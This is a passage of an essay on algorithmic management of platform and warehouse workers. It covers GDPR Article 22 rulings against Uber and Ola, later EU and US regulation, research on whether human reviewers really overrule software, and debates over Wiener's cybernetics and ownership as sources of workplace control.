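On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told them that its decision was final, and told only one what he was supposed to have done.

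The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing the account plainly had such effects, since it ended the contract and the income, so the dispute was about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

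Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a specialist team then investigated each case. A lower court had believed Uber in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both employees had to agree to close an account, and that the court accepted their work as "meaningful human intervention".

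The appeal court wanted evidence that the employees had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, says that Uber did not show that its Kraków team's work was much more than symbolic. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. It ruled that Uber had dismissed these three by automated decision, in breach of Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible that a person had decided.

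An interview can give the interviewer information that the software lacks, though it does not prove that she kept an open mind. If a detour looked like an attempt to inflate the fare, the driver might explain that a bridge was closed. Two employees who look only at the software's data are much less likely to find that out, however carefully they work.

The drivers had also asked how the automated decisions worked. Uber replied that its fraud detection methods were trade secrets and that fraudsters could use the information to avoid being caught. That worry is reasonable, because some people will cancel nine trips a day if a platform announces that it investigates anyone who cancels ten. But Uber had refused to explain anything, and the court found that it had not argued that a complete refusal was necessary. A company can usually tell a driver which trips it considers fraudulent, and why,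 without publishing all its thresholds.

The other two cases dealt more with the everyday running of the apps. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated trips. Across the three rulings, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating prices. The court granted most of the drivers' requests for information, according to the legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023).

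The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### The fine of August 2026

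The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 on a much larger scale. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and when it deactivated drivers, sometimes permanently, for low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

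Uber is appealing the fine. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, Reuters, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That number supports Uber's case against the size of the fine better than its case for needing automation. It comes to about one driver every three days, so one employee could have telephoned all of them. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on the number of drivers, and an appeal could well reduce it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an analysis that found companies had overturned or were still contesting close to 40 per cent of the value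 of GDPR fines.

A collective claim in the Dutch courts extends the dispute beyond dismissals. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the summons, argues that Uber breaks Article 22 whenever its system sets a driver's pay for a trip or decides who gets the trip. Economists working for the claimants estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary, and the drivers may not be typical because the data came from their access requests. The court has not decided the claim.

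Having a person review each fare is an impractical answer to this complaint. If a platform handled a million trips a day and a dispatcher spent 30 seconds on each, it would need more than a thousand dispatchers working eight-hour shifts, and passengers would have to wait for each review. A person could more usefully review the pay formula, which drivers could also challenge.

### What Article 22 leaves out

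Article 22 allows fully automated decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a worker who may lose her job by refusing hardly agrees freely. Wiener's principle against duress would support the same conclusion. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

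In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. The case concerned Schufa, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Article 22 might therefore apply to an employer whose managers sign every dismissal but nearly always follow the score.

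The article does not limit how fast employers may expect people to work or prevent employers from measuring them. The French judges who let Amazon keep its scanner indicators applied other parts of the GDPR.

The article may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the proposal would let a company decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

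### The Platform Work Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps more specific rights. Governments adopted it in October 2024 with no votes against (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that it is an employer unless the platform proves otherwise.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection matters because a reviewer who fears for her job has good reason not to overrule the software.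 Most of these rights cover self-employed workers too.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most did not. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) suggests that the fourth was Lithuania. Elsewhere, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until her government acts, but she can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly.

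The directive does not protect a packer in an ordinary warehouse. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces.

The EU's AI Act applies to warehouses, but only where the employer's system counts as AI. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit people, promote or dismiss them, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. The employer will have to tell workers about such a system before using it, and have people with the necessary competence and authority oversee it. The Act also requires developers to help those people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much.

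These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. A ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

### American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, instead regulates quotas themselves. Large warehouse employers must give each worker a written description of each of her quotas and of what may happen if she misses it. They cannot discipline her for missing a quota she was never told about, or one that would prevent her from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. She can also ask for her speed records from the previous 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington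 and Oregon have passed similar laws.

In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, repeating that it had no fixed quotas and that it compared workers with their colleagues. The commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. She had the better argument, because workers need to know how fast to work if the company can discipline them for being slower than others. A percentile rule makes the required speed very hard to put in writing, since nobody knows the week's threshold until the week is over.

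California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its notice requirements unfocused and its restrictions too broad. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, SB 947, in February 2026.

From 1 January 2027, regulations from California's privacy agency will require businesses within their scope to tell workers before using software to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in decisions such as dismissal. Human involvement will count only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions will not apply to an employer who meets this definition, so much depends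 on whether anyone checks that employers do meet it.

### Do reviewers disagree with the software?

Most of these laws rely on a person who is willing and able to overrule a system. Psychologists have long doubted that people can be relied on to do this. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed only about three-fifths of these events, while students without it noticed nearly all of them. The students with the computer also tended to follow its wrong advice, even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

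Something similar happened in Britain, with far more at stake. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, won convictions against more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, after faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Investigators, lawyers, judges and juries looked at these cases, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. The accused had no access to the system that held that evidence.

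People do not always defer to a system's recommendation. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They had reasons of their own to disagree, because they had heard the calls and could look up the families' records. Wiener's point about ataxia applies here too, since authority to stop a machine is of little use without independent information about what it is doing.

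In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. His evidence comes from government rather than private employers, but a platform's reviewers have less time and independence than many officials.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if she works independently. Suppose that software wrongly accuses 100 drivers, that each reviewer working alone would catch half of the mistakes, and that the company closes an account only if both reviewers uphold the accusation. Then 25 drivers lose their accounts if the reviewers work independently, 50 if the second always copies the first, and all 100 if both uphold every accusation. In all three cases, the company could truthfully say that two people had reviewed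 every decision.

The share of decisions that reviewers overturn does not reveal much either. A rate of 2 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody reads the files. An employer could find out which by slipping in decisions it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch, and a regulator could ask for the result.

Review can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A reviewer who has four minutes for each case is likely to end up in this position. By Wiener's argument, the people who set that limit are also responsible.

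### The employers' case for rules

Employers can reply that without software a supervisor would decide, and supervisors have favourites. Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000) analysed performance ratings of more than 4,000 managers by their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. More than half of the variation in the ratings reflected the peculiarities of the rater. A worker whose boss dislikes her may be much safer under a rule that treats everyone's late scans alike. Wiener granted in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a well-designed machine is faster and more uniform than a person.

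Overruling the software can also make decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that had started testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire people against the test's recommendation, but those who did so more often had employees who stayed for less time. This suggests that they were usually following a bias or a mistaken hunch rather than useful knowledge of their own.

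This is good evidence against giving managers unlimited discretion, but it applies only partly to discipline. The companies could check the hiring test against how long people stayed, but no later fact shows whether a packer deserved a warning for stopping to help a colleague. A rule can also be unfair even when it applies equally to everyone. If every worker may be idle for 30 minutes a shift, a pregnant woman who needs the toilet more often will use up her allowance sooner than the man beside her.

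Another advantage of rules is that outsiders can inspect them. A court can ask Uber for a threshold, but a supervisor may not admit a grudge even to himself.

An employer could combine the two by having software apply the same trigger to everyone and letting a reviewer, after hearing the worker, cancel a penalty but never add one. Managers might still excuse their friends more readily than others, but if they had to record each excuse, workers could compare them. The man in Washington state whose manager excused 14 of his 48 idle minutes could then find out whether colleagues who walked just as far to the toilet were also excused 14 minutes.

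## Whether domination comes from cybernetics or from its owners

A record of who excuses whom would make discipline fairer, but it would not explain why employers run such loops, or why the loops look so much like Wiener's science when he protested against using people as machine parts. Some writers think that people misused Wiener's ideas. Others blame the ideas themselves, or the firms' owners. Employers might also have built the same systems if Wiener had never lived.

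### Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener gave his own answer while discussing a review of *Cybernetics* that Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, wrote for *Le Monde* in December 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect facts about production, markets and opinion, work out what people were likely to do, and choose the best decision. He took the idea partly from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. With such a machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every game and could beat anyone without violence, by offering a choice between "immediate ruin" and "planned co-operation".

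Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. People change how they play when they see the results, so predictions about them go out of date. He cited the Gallup poll's failure in the 1948 American election as an example. He thought the game could stay stable only if most players remained ignorant while a skilled player exploited them, or if they had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a privileged few.

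A warehouse comes closer to Dubarle's world state than most governments do. The employer sees every packer's rate, but a packer may see only her own rate and rank. If packers learn to play the game too well, the employer can change the rules next week. The employer doesn't have to use force, because a packer who refuses to cooperate can lose her job. Unlike a subject of the world state, though, she can look for work somewhere else.

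Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to rule anybody by itself, and that the danger came from "what man makes of" it. He feared that a group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as "indifferent to human possibility" as if a machine had thought of them. He believed something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where officials applied game theory mechanically to policy.

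That conclusion does not put all the blame on users, because Wiener also worried about the techniques themselves. A technique that ignores human possibility is at fault whoever applies it. Under a percentile rule, for example, even a kind supervisor has to warn somebody. Nemenyi goes further and finds in Wiener's books a theory of a "new Fascism" that cybernetic machines made possible, or even inevitable. But "inevitable" is too strong, because Wiener kept urging scientists and unions to act differently.

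Heims is also undecided. He warns that cybernetics without Wiener's social philosophy could serve dehumanising ends, which places the blame on people who learned the techniques and ignored the ethics. But he adds that comparing people with automata so often "invites thinking about humans as in effect machines". If the comparison encourages the misuse, it is partly responsible for it.

The view that employers misuse cybernetics accounts better for who is guilty than for what causes the harm. It explains how one employer could use feedback cruelly and another kindly, but not why so many employers adopted idle-time reports and rankings without consulting one another.

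### The enemy pilot and the gunner

The historian of science Peter Galison looks for the source of the problem in the war work from which cybernetics grew. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), he explains that gunners could not see or question an enemy pilot. Wiener therefore treated the pilot and plane together as a black box, something known only by its inputs and outputs. It made no difference whether a swerve came from the pilot's nerves, a fault in the plane or a gust of wind.

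Wiener then described the gunner on his own side in the same way, as a set of delays between deciding to turn the gun, moving the controls and firing the shell. Galison points out that somebody could, at least sometimes, have asked the gunner what he was thinking, but the method made this unnecessary. Galison sees this treatment of the gunner as part of a cycle in which people form a picture of their enemy and the picture "begins to work back on us".

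A packer, like the gunner, can be asked to explain her actions. Her manager could ask why she stopped scanning for 40 seconds, but software that responds to the gap does not use her answer. Wiener had to ignore what the enemy pilot was thinking because he could not ask him, but an employer who ignores what a packer is thinking does so by choice.

In 1943 Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow applied the idea to purpose in general, in a paper that treated purposeful behaviour as behaviour an observer can interpret as directed towards a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this would cover almost anything, including a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener and Rosenblueth answered that the devices they had in mind, unlike the clock, correct themselves by feedback. Hayles notes that they had to look inside the devices to say so, although their method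 was supposed to judge by behaviour alone.

The dispute matters for work because a packer who speeds up whenever she falls below 100 parcels an hour behaves as if meeting that rate were her purpose. She may actually be working to pay the rent, and she may think the target is dangerous. Someone who studied only her changes in speed would miss her disagreement with the target.

Galison allows that cybernetics can be used without its wartime purpose. He rejects the view that people who borrow part of a movement always take on the whole of it, but also the view that they can borrow any part and leave its history behind. His example is that the Nazis developed life jackets in concentration camps, and nobody endorses the camps by wearing one. Similarly, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used feedback to understand societies, not to aim weapons.

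The wartime predictor also differed from warehouse software in two ways. It forecast what a pilot would do, whereas the software is meant to change what a packer does. It also began afresh with each pilot, because Wiener found that one man's record was a poor guide to another's, while a percentile rule judges each packer by what the others have done. Galison's history therefore explains a habit of leaving out people's reasons much better than it explains targets and discipline.

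### Good machines and rigid machines

Hayles finds a conflict between Wiener's belief in free individuals who govern their own lives and his wish to show that people and machines are the same kind of system. She argues that people and machines look similar from his point of view because his method ignores internal structure, and so leaves out much of what makes them different.

According to Hayles, Wiener eased the conflict by distinguishing good machines, which are flexible, learn from experience and serve as people's allies, from bad ones, which are rigid and reduce people to cogs. This let him condemn oppression as a fault of rigid machinery without asking whether his own science contributed to it. Hayles is unfair to say that his only remedy for workers displaced by an automatic factory was a platitude about not letting machines take over, since he had offered a union his help. But she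 is right that he blamed rigidity too much.

Amazon bases its expected rates on what a site's workers have recently achieved. Wiener favoured flexible systems over rigid ones, so by his standard this system is a good one. But many packers would prefer a fixed minimum, though it is more rigid, because a system that learns can press them harder.

Wiener could answer that the loop adjusts only the pace, and that nobody in it reconsiders what the pace is for. This is a good answer, but it implies that flexibility cannot be what separates a humane system from an inhuman one. Whether the people inside the system can question its purpose matters much more.

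### Cybernetics as a doctrine of government

*The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, by the French radical collective Tiqqun, gives the most hostile account. It opens with a sentence from Dubarle's review and argues that cybernetics has replaced liberalism as the story that justifies how people are ruled. Liberals held that individuals who pursue their own interests serve the common good. In the cybernetic story, people's behaviour can be programmed and reprogrammed, and it ultimately serves to keep a larger system going. Governing then means gathering as much information as possible and correcting any deviation.

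Tiqqun does not think anyone planned this, and describes the founders as "a handful of ordinary men" whom the war had mobilised. Tiqqun considers criticising the doctrine a waste of time, since it is now part of how capitalism and the state work, and calls on people to fight it instead.

Some workplace software fits the description. When a system totals every unexplained pause and the worker is asked to justify it, time is suspect unless somebody has measured it. But Tiqqun applies the same account to policing, advertising, the internet and genetic engineering. An account this broad cannot explain differences that matter a great deal to workers, such as why one warehouse uses a percentile rule and another a fixed quota, or why a French court let Amazon measure pauses but limited how it could store the results.

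*The Cybernetic Delirium of Norbert Wiener* also treats cybernetics as a form of social control, but gives more attention to its two sides. The essay calls the idea of feedback both perverse and utopian. Feedback lets some people control others, but it also makes the controllers depend on messages from the people they control. The essay quotes Donna Haraway, a historian of science, on how this way of thinking entered industry and turned the worker into a "system-component whose error rates must be controlled". The phrase describes a packer's position well, but it does not identify who profits from the lower error rate.

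### The cybernetisation of production

Marxist writers start by asking whether domination comes from cybernetics or from its owners. *From the smart factory to the self-organisation of capital* describes a long "cybernetisation of production" that runs from scientific management through management cybernetics and digital process control to today's networked factories. In this account, owners first needed managers to watch and correct workers, then looked for machines that could do the work of both.

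The article draws on 20 interviews with managers and engineers in southern Germany, including the developer of the sensor glove and the manager who wanted workers to "tune" themselves. In one company, a desk could switch on a "motivation light" when the worker's performance fell. Another developer said his planning system would remove management's influence almost completely, leaving managers to make decisions only when materials ran short or something exceptional happened.

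The article's main claim is that such systems connect the whole organisation to the "will of capital" by cutting out managers who make mistakes, rather than simply giving managers more power. For example, a foreman might let a tired crew slow down, but if software sets the schedule directly from incoming orders, nobody on the shop floor has the authority to let them.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, a media scholar whose *Cyber-Proletariat* (2015) blames capitalism for the way information technology has spread, wrote that "the worker is part of the machine". Wiener had said almost the same about people used as cogs. But Wiener thought government bureaus and armies treated people this way as readily as corporations did, while Dyer-Witheford traces it to the pursuit of profit.

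An interview with a German car manager gives this view some support. He thought automation created problems for society but not for his company, and he expected the company to discuss them "when people can't afford our cars anymore". Wiener had feared in 1949 that employers would reason this way. The larger thesis has weaker support, because most of the people interviewed were describing what they hoped to build or sell. By the article's own account, the new factory existed mainly in the heads of industrialists, managers and technocrats. Amazon also still employs a great many junior managers.

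### Was Wiener a socialist?

Adamson thinks Wiener himself saw ownership as the cause of domination. His main evidence is Wiener's call for a society based on something other than buying and selling, which Wiener said would take planning and struggle. Marxists noticed Wiener early. *The Militant*, an American socialist paper, cited him in 1950 on capitalism's failure to share the benefits of technology, and in 1962 Che Guevara said socialists ought to use cybernetics. Wiener also threatened to resign from MIT if it dismissed a colleague for Communist connections.

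Wiener never called himself a socialist. In 1964 he described his position as "neither pro- nor anticommunist but antirigidity". The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* compares science under totalitarian governments to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen changes the rules as she pleases. Wiener thought Marxist governments were as arbitrary as fascist ones.

Adamson is right that Wiener did not trust the market to look after workers. But Wiener gave no sign that he thought public ownership would be enough. A state factory run entirely by orders from above would have been as much a machine of flesh and blood as a private one.

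Soviet history showed that this fear was reasonable. Until the mid-1950s, Soviet critics attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois perversion" that turned workers into extensions of the machine. Yet in 1936, long before anyone there had heard of cybernetics, the government had raised output norms across industry after the miner Alexei Stakhanov and other record-breakers showed how much more a worker could produce. No private owner profited, but workers' targets still rose because some of them had worked faster.

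Socialists later took up cybernetics with enthusiasm. The Polish economist Oskar Lange held that the same principles govern automatic equipment and the economy. Mueller, in *Control*, counts Lange, Project Cybersyn in Chile, and the American engineers who called themselves Technocrats as examples of one mistake, treating a society as a machine and forgetting that its members have aims of their own. Hui (2024), in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, notes that cybernetics can serve socialist, communist or free-market management, and that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek thought it described the workings of markets well.

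Mueller is easier on companies. He says that an organisation, unlike a society, is supposed to have a definite objective, which makes it more like a designed machine. That is too generous, because the objective belongs to the people in charge, and packers do not give up their own aims when they clock in. If it is a mistake to forget that citizens have their own aims, the same is true of employees.

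### Did employers need Wiener?

All these explanations would be less relevant if cybernetics had contributed nothing to modern management. The claim that Wiener's ideas influenced the people who built the systems is separate from the claim that the systems work in the way he described. Evidence of influence would be a path from Wiener to the designers, such as a book they read, a teacher they had or a consultant they hired. To show likeness, it is enough to find a measurement, a target and a correction. Such likeness can arise without influence, just as the eyes of octopuses and humans are remarkably alike although they evolved separately.

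The evidence for the likeness is strong. Amazon's own letters and screens show all three, and its feedback loop has the same problems with delay and overcorrection as the guns.

The case for influence is much weaker, because employers already had most of the parts. Taylor was timing workers before Wiener was born. By the 1920s accountants were comparing the actual cost of a job with a standard cost and reporting the difference to managers, which is a slow feedback loop on paper. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Western Electric, drew the first control chart, which helps show when a factory's output has strayed outside the normal range. According to Nemenyi, even the engineering terms "negative feedback" and "positive feedback" came from Bell Laboratories in the 1920s.

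Operations research, the use of mathematics to find the best plan for an operation, is another likely ancestor. It developed in the armed forces during the Second World War and spread to business afterwards. Software that calculates the shortest route for a warehouse picker belongs to this tradition and needs no feedback from her. Mueller finds that companies applied some cybernetic ideas in the 1960s with limited success, and that systems analysis became one more technique for management consultants.

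Some direct evidence supports the other side, beginning with Stafford Beer's contact with Wiener. *From the smart factory to the self-organisation of capital* reports an interview with a management consultant who said that management systems have to apply Beer's Viable System Model. In most of the interviews, though, the managers and engineers referred to cybernetic theory only implicitly. An engineer can learn about feedback from any control textbook without learning anything about Wiener.

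Galison suggests a broader path, through the thousands of engineers and scientists who came out of the war with experience of feedback systems. The American radar programme alone had cost about $2 billion. These people would have understood Wiener at once, but also known how to build such systems without him. The philosopher Mathieu Triclot, in a chapter of the collection edited by Hui, describes what followed as "a cybernetics without cybernetics". The field never established itself in universities, but its vocabulary and devices spread everywhere. He now associates them with companies such as Amazon and Google.

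Wiener therefore probably had a modest and mostly indirect influence on the management of labour. This weakens the charge of misuse, because a company can hardly misuse a science that its engineers never consulted. It also weakens any account that traces a direct line from Wiener's model of the enemy pilot to the management of packers. It doesn't affect the argument that a black box leaves out people's reasons, which is true whoever invented it, and it makes little difference to the argument about ownership.

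### The same technique under other owners

A better way to choose between the explanations is to ask what should happen when the ownership or the rules change but the technique doesn't. Suppose a warehouse uses scanners and warns its slowest packers. The packers might buy the warehouse and elect its managers, or the owner might stay while the packers win a veto over the target.

| If the main cause is | Packers own the warehouse | Same owner, packers can veto the target |
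|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the people in charge | The result depends on what the members want | Work improves if the veto blocks harmful targets |
| Treating people as black boxes | Members still judge one another by their scans | The pace may ease, but reasons still count for little |
| Ownership | Pressure eases, unless competitors force the pace | Relief is partial, and the owner looks for ways round the veto |

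No experiment has tested all of this, and Cybersyn ended too soon to do so. The existing evidence weighs most strongly against the idea that the technique determines the outcome. Krzywdzinski and his colleagues found that the effects of wearable devices depended on workers' bargaining power, and the operators behind the curtains in Bernstein's study even asked for a screen of their own.

The same findings challenge the view that only a change of ownership can help, because the firms kept the same owners. Amazon fits that view better, since its senior leaders cited productivity when they refused to make the pause in discipline permanent. Their own staff had warned them about injuries, so they did not decide out of ignorance, though they may have doubted the research.

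Worker-owned firms offer a more direct test. Edward Greenberg, a political scientist who studied cooperative plywood mills in the American north-west, found that they used far fewer supervisors than conventional mills did, so ownership evidently mattered there. But the members were still subject to control, since people who share the profits have good reason to watch one another.

A cooperative also has to compete. Suppose a conventional warehouse pays $20 an hour and its packers handle 100 parcels an hour, so that labour costs 20 cents a parcel. Members of a cooperative who want to work at 80 parcels an hour can match that cost only by paying themselves $16. Competition limits their choice, but unlike the packers in the conventional warehouse, they can decide together whether a slower day is worth giving up $4 an hour.
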